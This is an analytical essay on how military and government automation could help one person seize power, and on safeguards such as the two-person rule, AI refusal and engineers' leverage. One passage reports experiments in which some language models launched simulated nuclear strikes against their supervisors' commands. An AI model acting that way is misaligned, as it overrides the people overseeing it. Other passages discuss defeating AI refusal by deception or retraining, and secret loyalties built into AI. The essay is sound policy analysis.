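Wellerstein accepts that the military would find a way to avoid carrying out an obviously deranged order. He worries more about an order that is merely rash, arrives through the correct channels and passes every check. In that case, relying on disobedience means "hoping things will break in a way that would be convenient". Kurtz (2024), in *Worried about POTUS Nuclear Weapons Authorization?*, argues instead that the military's integrity can be counted on. But an officer with integrity may still not know what to do with an order that looks lawful, and anyone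 planning to abuse the system has good reason to make the order look ordinary.

### How automation gathers control at the top

The same problem could spread to armies, navies and air forces. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) describes a military as a network in which orders flow downwards. For example, a general orders the capture of an island, and officers at each level turn this into narrower orders until somebody steers a particular ship to particular coordinates. The system depends on obedience, but each person can question an order, carry it out slowly or refuse it if it is plainly illegal, so a corrupt order doesn't automatically spread to everyone below.

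Torges argues that replacing these people with perfectly loyal machines removes that protection one layer at a time. The US Air Force is developing drones that fly alongside a crewed aircraft and take directions from it, replacing human wingmen who could have hesitated. Next, a lead drone might be ordered to suppress the air defences in an area and assign the attacks to other drones. If automation continued up the chain of command, only one human would be left, at the top of a network that faithfully carried out that person's will. An outside hacker, a disloyal insider or an AI system with aims of its own could then control the whole force by taking over the top.

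The danger grows well before that point, because it depends on how few people control a decisive share of the force. Suppose a plotter needs 60% of an army and each commander has an independent 30% chance of joining. If 1,000 commanders control equal shares, the plotter has almost no chance of getting enough support. With ten commanders the chance is about 5%, and with one it is 30%. Real commanders influence one another, as the coups Singh studied show, so having 1,000 of them is a weaker safeguard than this calculation suggests.

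Jake Steckler, a former company commander in the US Army, doubts that armed forces will hand over control quickly. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) mainly argues against the idea that rogue AI could seize military power, but his points about equipment apply here too. He was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and weapons, and a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it. Today's "AI-enabled" drones mostly have human pilots and need people to launch them. The Pentagon also changes slowly, and used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019.

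This is good evidence against a sudden change, but a coup doesn't require control of 2 million troops on 750 overseas bases. President Yoon needed to close only one building for one night. A few automated units near the capital could matter more than thousands of crewed tanks elsewhere, especially if the crews waited to see who won.

Planning may also change faster than weapons. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, in a military campaign called Operation Epic Fury. Soldiers still carried out that campaign, but if software does more of the planning, fewer people will learn of an operation early enough to object or leak it.

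### Three safeguards and the one commanders dislike

Torges proposes borrowing three kinds of protection from nuclear forces. Some work better than others against a commander who has the legal authority to give orders and uses it to seize power.

| Safeguard | How it works | Effect on a forged order | Effect on a lawful commander who stages a coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity of command | Units use cryptography to check that an order is genuine | Blocks it | None, because the order is genuine |
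| Containment | Each command post controls only part of the force, and the parts don't all share one weakness | Limits the damage | Helps only if the commander can't reach every part |
| Soundness of command | A second person must approve, or units refuse orders that fail a narrow test such as legality | May catch it | Can stop the coup if the commander can't replace whoever refuses |

Commanders have good reason to want integrity and containment, which keep hackers and mutineers from taking control of their forces. Integrity also makes a coup from the top more reliable, because rivals cannot countermand its orders with false ones. Soundness of command does the most to prevent a ruler from seizing power, but it limits the commander, who usually has to agree before anyone can introduce it. Torges therefore expects commanders to resist it.

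At the 2017 hearing, Udall suggested requiring a second person, such as the vice president, to approve a nuclear first strike. McKeon was not sure it would be wise to dilute the president's authority as commander-in-chief. Feaver warned that such a law would raise constitutional questions and should not weaken deterrence, and Kehler agreed with both of them. None of the three stood to lose any power, so self-interest isn't the only reason people resist this safeguard.

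Udall's choice of the vice president was a good one, however, because a president can replace a defence secretary who refuses to approve a strike but cannot dismiss the vice president. Applying the rule only to first strikes would also answer much of the concern about deterrence, because the president could still retaliate alone and without delay. A similar rule for automated forces could let one commander defend against an attack but require a second person's approval before the machines operate in the country's own cities.

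### China's promise of human command

China's official position on military AI sounds like a safeguard against this. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles from the army's newspaper, the *People's Liberation Army Daily*. The newspaper argues that machines may sort data and suggest options, but a human commander must make the final decision because only a human can bear responsibility for war. The number of articles explicitly making this argument rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

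The increase is less dramatic than it looks, because the newspaper's articles mentioning AI also rose, from 967 to 2,513 over the same period. The share insisting on the commander's final say rose only from just under 5% to about 6%. Lim also counted articles by keywords and nearby phrases, which measures how often the newspaper uses certain language, not what officers believe. The newspaper belongs to the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, and prints nothing without official approval, so its articles are good evidence of an official position that has lasted for years.

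Xi Jinping chairs that commission as leader of the Communist Party, and five of the six other members he appointed in 2022 are gone. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the head of the joint staff, for serious violations of discipline and law. They were the last two members with substantial operational experience. The remaining general, Zhang Shengmin, has spent his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field.

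The reasons for the removals are uncertain. The official explanation may be true but incomplete, and some analysts think that Zhang Youxia and Liu disagreed with Xi about how quickly the forces could modernise. Lim suggests that Xi might leave the posts empty because he accepts weaker armed forces in exchange for political reliability, or because he sees the commission as mostly ceremonial now that he can exercise authority through his personal staff.

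Lim wrote in August that Xi could refill the commission at a single meeting of the party's Central Committee. The Central Committee met in October and promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body. Zhang was still the commission's only member besides Xi, according to Wu's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026). Caixin's list of personnel changes, *五中全会人事调整一览 张升民上将增选为中央政治局委员* (2026), also includes 33 full and alternate Central Committee members whom the party had expelled.

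Xi has been filling posts further down. CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported in August that newly promoted generals had taken over key commands, though acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many other senior posts. The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026) described how, in November, observers identified new heads of the regional theatre commands from their insignia and seats at a meeting in Beijing. So Xi seems willing to appoint people to carry out orders while leaving the body where senior officers could discuss those orders with him nearly empty.

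It is unclear how much of a check has disappeared, because the commission may never have been able to refuse Xi. Under China's "Chairman Responsibility System", only the chairman can authorize a nuclear launch, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. Even without a veto, experienced officers can restrain a leader by telling him that a plan won't work. Lim cites the analyst Joel Wuthnow's concern that commanders who arrive in the late 2020s will have better credentials but less standing to challenge Xi's optimism about a war.

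One man could make every decision without breaking the promise of human command in the army's newspaper. He could also do so without violating the principle, agreed by the United States and China and discussed in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, that AI should never decide to use nuclear weapons. Such commitments protect against a machine acting without a human, but a refusal check needs at least two humans, one to give the order and another to refuse it.

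### False reports as a limit on Xi's machines

American researchers whom Lim cites think China's leaders may want AI to make up for commanders they consider weak and don't fully trust. Lim doubts this will work, because decision-support software needs honest information about troops and supplies. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear has good reason to report that his unit is ready when it isn't, and the software will treat the report as fact.

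The authorities know about the lying. In rules issued at the end of 2025, the commission warned against "false war-preparedness" and invented training results. The newspaper used a term for data fabrication six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. Yet Lim found no article linking false reports made under political pressure to the quality of military AI, perhaps because the blame would fall on Xi's campaign.

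A ruler may therefore still need thousands of people to cooperate by reporting honestly, even after machines have taken over much of the planning. They can withhold that cooperation without openly refusing anything, much as South Korean soldiers slowed an operation without disobeying. But false reports don't reliably prevent a seizure of power. They may make a ruler overconfident and lead him to attempt something he would otherwise have avoided. They also matter less for systems that rely on cameras, radar and other sensors, which might provide nearly all the information a ruler needs to clear a square or surround a parliament.

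### Building refusal into the machines

If automation removes people who might refuse an order, the machines that replace them could be designed to refuse. In 2025 Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors proposed "law-following AI", agents that obey the law even when the people directing them want otherwise. In its 2026 constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the many hands that seizures of power have always needed, and to refuse to help. Both proposals fit Torges's third safeguard, in which units lower down reject orders that fail a narrow test.

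AI refusal would have advantages over human refusal. A model has no career to protect, no family for a ruler to threaten and no use for money. It could check orders at every level of an automated force, where Torges fears that nobody would check them. Developers can also test a model on thousands of illegal orders before anyone depends on it, whereas nobody could be sure how Pence would act until he acted.

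However, the number of machines would give a false impression of safety. Suppose 10,000 drones run copies of one model, and there is a 10% chance that the model will mistake a particular illegal order for a legal one. If it does, all 10,000 will obey. This is an extreme form of correlated compliance, and it makes the drones a single holder for the purpose of stopping a seizure of power. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for a related problem in military command, where reliance on shared models removes the variety of thinking that helps people notice what the models miss.

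Copies of the same model also refuse the same orders, which can help stop a seizure of power. When Richardson and then Ruckelshaus refused to fire the Watergate special prosecutor, Nixon could turn to Bork, who agreed. If one drone rejects a plotter's order, the other drones running that model will reject it too, so the plotter would have to deceive the model, change it or use a different one.

Deception may be the easiest of these. A soldier sent to a parliament can see that the supposed terrorists are elderly legislators, but a model that knows only what its operators tell it might believe a false report of an armed attack and conclude that force was lawful. Requiring three separately developed models to approve an order would reduce the 10% risk to 0.1% if their mistakes were independent. But if all three relied on the same false report, they would probably make the same mistake.

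The armed forces can also replace a model that refuses certain orders with another company's model that accepts them. A law requiring every supplier to build in the same refusals would make this harder, at least until the government changed the law.

Whoever can retrain the model has the most control over whether it refuses. A president who dismisses a general can't be certain that the next one will obey, and sounding out candidates about a coup risks exposing it. Someone with access to the model's training could train it not to refuse and privately test the new version on the planned order in thousands of simulations, until it complied every time. No one would resign, and the public might have no letter like Sassoon's to read.

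AI refusal therefore has much the same weakness as the two-person rule. It could stop a rebellious colonel who can command the drones but can't alter them, which would be valuable because many coups begin with officers below the top. It would do little against a ruler who controls the AI's training. Anthropic's instructions to Claude have the same problem, because Anthropic wants Claude to refuse but can also change what it will refuse.

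Commanders also have a legitimate reason to be wary of machines that can overrule them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes 2025 experiments in which researchers put 12 language models in simulated crises. Some of the models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. Those models are now old and the crises were fictional, but the result illustrates how disobedience can make a situation worse. A machine that is only allowed to refuse to act is much safer than one allowed to act on its own judgment, although even refusal could be disastrous if the country were under attack.

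Automated forces would need a narrow test for refusing orders, and legality alone may be too vague. In 2017, witnesses could not give senators a precise standard for an illegal nuclear order, but programmers would have to write one down. More specific rules might work better, such as standing down after parliament votes to end martial law, provided the machines could verify the vote without relying on the president.

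Such a rule would be only as strong as the procedure for changing it. If the defence minister could approve a software update alone, a president would need to win over only one person, whom he could also dismiss. It would be much harder to get around a requirement that the developer, the legislature and a court each approve the update, especially if each could inspect the new version and the machines rejected any update without all three approvals. The president might then seek the help of the technicians who install the updates and keep the system running.

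## The engineers who keep an AI system running

A ruler who has automated the army and the ministries still needs people, though perhaps only a few, to repair and update the machines. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier think this is a serious flaw in the idea of an automated dictatorship. In *The AI Autocrat* (Foreign Affairs, 1 October 2026), they argue that a ruler who replaces untrustworthy subordinates with AI comes to depend on a small technical staff whose work he can't judge.

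### Work the ruler cannot check

Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, argues that automation appeals to dictators because capable subordinates have long been a threat to them. A general good enough to win wars is also well placed to lead a coup, so dictators often appoint loyal mediocrities and put up with bad government. AI appears to offer a way out, because a ruler can use it to watch officials for signs of disloyalty or to do their jobs.

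Governments have started using AI both to monitor officials and to replace workers. In China, a system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. The head of the Russian network RT has boasted that some of its news anchors don't exist, so they need no salary and the police can't arrest them. Such anchors also can't protest on air, as Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Russia's Channel One, did in March 2022 when she burst onto the set of the evening news with a sign against the war (Schneier, 2026, *Essays*). In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of the federal government's operations within two years.

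Engineers still have to build, maintain and retrain these systems. They choose which threats the software flags and what information reaches the ruler, and nobody in the palace may notice a change. Gunitsky gives the example of the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin's march on Moscow in 2023, when Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. In a future revolt, engineers who had made a deal with the challenger could send alerts a few hours late or let the cameras' recognition software fail. South Korean soldiers delayed in much the same way, but a ruler would find it even harder to tell an engineer's delay from an ordinary fault.

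There is clearer evidence that rulers need technical workers than that those workers can restrain them. When IT specialists began to leave Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the government offered tech workers deferments from conscription, exempted their firms from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. When it mobilised men for the war that September, it gave IT workers waivers. Gunitsky explains that a government can't know in advance which few engineers it will need and can't train replacements quickly, so it has to hold on to the whole profession.

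Russia also needed programmers for its banks and telephone networks, so it would have wanted to keep them even if it had no plan to automate the state. These programmers had leverage because they could emigrate, but those who accepted draft deferments stayed and kept working. By keeping many engineers in the country, the government also made each of them easier to replace.

The officials whom Zero Trust monitored resisted it, and local governments began to roll the system back in 2019 under their pressure. The officials had influence because the state still needed them to run its towns and counties. Their success suggests that automating a government can stall halfway, but it is little evidence of what engineers could do after the officials had gone.

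### What the Praetorian Guard sold

Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the soldiers who guarded Rome's emperors. In March AD 193 the Praetorian Guard killed the emperor Pertinax, less than three months into his reign, and auctioned his throne. According to the historian Cassius Dio, who was a senator at the time, Pertinax's father-in-law bid up to 20,000 sesterces per soldier at the Guard's camp, but Didius Julianus, a rich senator, won with a bid of 25,000.

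Julianus ruled for 66 days. Septimius Severus marched on Rome with an army from the Danube, and the guards abandoned Julianus even though he had paid them. Severus then dismissed the whole Guard and filled its ranks from his own legions.

Pertinax needed the guards, and they ended his rule, but they did not protect Rome from rulers who took power by force or money. A holder who refuses to cooperate denies a would-be ruler something he needs, but if the holder sells that cooperation to a rival, somebody still takes power, possibly somebody worse. An engineer who disables a dictator's surveillance so that a general can replace him is more like the guards than like Richardson or Pence.

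The risk that engineers will betray them to a rival might still discourage some plotters. Suppose a plotter values a successful coup at 100 and expects to lose 200 if he is betrayed. The coup is worth attempting only if he thinks the chance of betrayal is below one in three. Greedy engineers could therefore deter a seizure of power even if none of them objected to it. They would be less likely to deter a dictator already in office, who might face prison or death if he stepped down and so has little to lose by staying.

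### Who makes the arrest

Surveillance software can give a ruler a list of suspects, but somebody must then detain them. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that autocrats still rely on coercion, and that the people who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey. If that is right, police and soldiers remain a much larger group of holders than the engineers.

Even before an arrest, people may have to decide which warnings to believe. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) considers a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If it is right 99% of the time about both threats and innocent people, it will probably catch all ten but will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat. If each alert takes an hour to check, the state needs about 10,000 hours, or 250 forty-hour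 weeks, to check them all. Citizens also learn to use coded language or leave their phones at home, so engineers have to keep retraining the system.

This difficulty is easier to solve than Anastasopoulos and Lian's example suggests. They think better AI can't remove it because real dissidents are so rare. But a second test that is also 99% accurate and makes independent mistakes would cut the false alarms from 10,000 to about 100 while keeping nearly all ten threats. Independent mistakes require different information, though, and two programs that read the same intercepted messages would often make the same mistakes.

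A ruler may also care little about punishing the innocent. Iran installed AI-driven cameras to find women who broke its dress code, but they did not prevent huge protests in January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. The regime still depended on people willing to shoot, and it found enough of them.

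Some enforcement already needs fewer willing people. During China's Covid restrictions, a colour on a person's phone determined whether they could travel or enter public places. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest. Staff at stations and entrances still had to turn people away, but they only had to check the colour and did not need to know they were stopping a protester. Robots that could make arrests would remove much of what remains of Lian's objection. Until then, a ruler needs both the engineers and the police, and either group may refuse to help him.

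### Five days at OpenAI

The best-documented test of AI workers' leverage was a dispute over control of a company, not an attempt to seize a state. A non-profit board governed OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. In November 2023 the board had six members, including Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, so a majority against Altman required all four of the others.

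One of the four was the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. He had also written the three outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying.

| Date in 2023 | What happened |
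|---|---|
| Friday 17 November | The four directors dismiss Altman, saying he was not consistently candid with them. Brockman resigns, and Mira Murati becomes interim chief executive |
| Sunday 19 November | Talks about Altman's return fail, and the board appoints Emmett Shear in Murati's place |
| Monday 20 November | Microsoft offers jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who follows them. Employees threaten to leave unless the board resigns and reinstates the two men |
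| Tuesday 21 November | OpenAI announces that Altman will return under a new board |
| Wednesday 29 November | Altman formally resumes his post |

More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed the letter threatening to leave. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Of the six directors, only Adam D'Angelo, one of the four who had voted against Altman, kept his seat, and two new members joined him. Altman did not rejoin the board until March 2024.

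The four directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman as chief executive. WilmerHale, a law firm that later reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded that they had acted within their discretion, though it also found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. But the directors could not run the company without hundreds of others. Sutskever testified that he had not expected the staff to cheer the decision or to feel strongly about it either way.

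Several things made the employees' threat effective. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied its computers, so it could offer them somewhere to continue the same work. Many also stood to make money from a planned sale of employees' shares. The sale valued the company at about $86 billion and might not have gone ahead if the company collapsed. Employees could also see from the growing list of signatures that they would not be leaving alone. Helen Toner, one of the ousted directors, argued in a podcast interview in May 2024 that employees had heard of only two possible outcomes, Altman's immediate return or the company's destruction, and that some feared retaliation if he came back.

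This is strong evidence for the weakest-link argument's claim that people whose labour is necessary can defeat those in charge. But the employees used their leverage to restore a powerful executive and remove the directors who were meant to check him. Whether the employees were right depends on whether the directors had good reasons, which people who were there still dispute. In either case, engineers may protect a ruler they like against a court or a parliament.

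The threat also depended on Microsoft's offer of jobs. Without it, employees who quit would have lost their incomes, and fewer might have signed. Engineers who refused to serve a dictator might get a similar offer from a foreign government willing to take them in, or from a rival general who wanted the system for himself.

### When AI does the upkeep

Fewer than 70 OpenAI employees did not sign the 2023 letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned, and they could not have kept the company going by themselves. If AI had allowed so few people to do all the work, and these employees had the right skills, the board might have been able to hold out. With the same AI and staff, a chief executive could have ignored a similar revolt.

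Gunitsky expects AI to need human engineers for the foreseeable future, although he mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that the systems would soon be fully autonomous. Software maintenance will probably be automated first, since an AI system can rewrite and test code without doing any physical work. People would still have to replace broken chips and repair the cooling until robots could do it. A ruler can judge these repairs more easily than a data scientist's work, because he can see whether the machine is running. Many more people can also learn to make them.

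The harm a strike by the engineers would do to a ruler depends on how soon the system fails and how soon he can replace them. Suppose a surveillance system fails after 10 days without maintenance, and the ruler needs 30 days to find substitutes. The strike leaves him without the system for 20 days. If AI can make enough routine repairs to keep the system running for 60 days, he can replace the engineers before it fails.

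Even without such improvements, withholding upkeep is too slow to stop a sudden coup. Yoon's attempt lasted about six hours, and most computer systems can run that long without attention. To stop a coup within hours, the engineers would have to shut the machines down themselves, which takes more courage than staying at home and is easier to trace and punish. Refusing to do maintenance is more useful against a ruler who needs the system for years.

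An engineer with access to the system can betray the ruler even if AI could do the engineer's job. The engineer might, for example, have a password that a rival would pay for. Refusing to work stops being a threat once the ruler can manage without the engineers, but they can still betray him until he locks them out. A ruler with good AI maintenance has a strong reason to replace the engineers and lock them out, which would end both threats.

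He would then have to trust whoever built the maintenance system. Davidson and colleagues think leaders within AI projects are the most likely people to build in secret loyalties, especially if they have replaced their own employees with AI that obeys only them. At OpenAI, hundreds of employees could confront the board because the company needed them. A company with no such employees would also have fewer people to notice if its head had secretly made a government's software obey him as well as the government.

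### Suppliers who can cut off access

Most autocracies can't build the most advanced AI, so the engineers they depend on may work for a foreign company. Gunitsky points to a giant data centre in Abu Dhabi, which OpenAI and Oracle will operate under American law. Even if the UAE's rulers controlled every official and soldier in the country, they would still need permission from both companies and the United States government to keep using it.

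The American government showed in June 2026 that it could withdraw access to AI models. Anthropic released its Fable model on 9 June, and three days later an export-control order barred foreign nationals from using it. Schneier explains that the company couldn't tell Americans from foreigners, so it shut the model off for everyone. According to Gunitsky, the order covered Anthropic's two most advanced models and the government lifted it on 30 June. A ministry that ran entirely on either model would have stopped working for 18 days.

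However, the people who gave that order were worried about the model's dangers, not a coup. A supplier's government may decide that a friendly dictator is worth keeping, or cut off an elected government over a trade dispute. Its power to refuse could be very effective, but the affected country's citizens cannot control how it is used.

Rulers have accepted this kind of risk before. Byzantine emperors employed the Varangian Guard, recruited largely from Scandinavia, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid a company run by the American Erik Prince half a billion dollars to build a foreign battalion for putting down revolts. Foreign soldiers appeal to a ruler because they have few friends among the people they may have to shoot and few ties to the ruler's local rivals. Foreign engineers appeal for the same reasons, although their own government can call them home.

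A ruler refused by one AI company can also turn to another. In March 2026 the US defence department replaced Anthropic with OpenAI. Schneier, in *Essays in the Category "AI and Large Language Models"*, attributes the change to Anthropic's insistence that the department not use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That dispute was over contract terms, but a company's refusal would have the same weakness in a seizure of power, because a ruler could keep asking until another company agreed, as Nixon did with his officials.

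Sanctions can cut off many suppliers at once, though The Insider reports that Russia and North Korea still import AI chips through semi-legal schemes and pay a premium for them. A model that a government has downloaded onto its own machines is harder to cut off, because the developer can't disable it from abroad. A ruler who prepares for a cut-off can therefore make do with a model well behind the best available, which may still be good enough to run a police force.

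### Buying, watching or duplicating a small staff

A government that depends on 20 engineers may find it cheapest to pay them extremely well. Even if each used that dependence to demand $10 million a year, the total would be $200 million, which many governments could save by dismissing a fraction of their officials. Russia's deferments and subsidised mortgages cost it far less per person. But highly paid engineers could still accept money from a rival, as the Praetorian Guard did.

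A ruler can therefore have them watched. Nagawa (2026) argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that civil servants have been able to resist abuses of power partly because politicians could not observe them perfectly. AI is removing that limit by combining records that used to sit in separate systems, so leaders can identify and punish large numbers of disloyal officials. A staff of 20 is much easier to watch than a civil service. But if the 20 also maintain the surveillance system, they can hide their messages from it, so the ruler needs somebody else to watch them.

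This is a reason to have two teams, which would also protect him against refusal. If either team can keep the system running and each has an independent 30% chance of refusing, the chance that both refuse, and so shut the system down, is only 9%. But a second team gives a rival somebody else to bribe, which makes betrayal more likely unless each team can spot what the other is doing. If each team has a 10% chance of selling access and either could do serious damage alone, the chance of betrayal rises from 10% to 19%.

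AI might supply that supervision. Gunitsky and Schneier's argument depends on the ruler being unable to judge technical work, but a second AI system could read every change the engineers made and explain it to him in plain language. He could rent that system from a company in a country hostile to the first supplier's, so the two companies would be unlikely to cooperate against him. But the second company's government would then have a detailed view of how his police and army worked.
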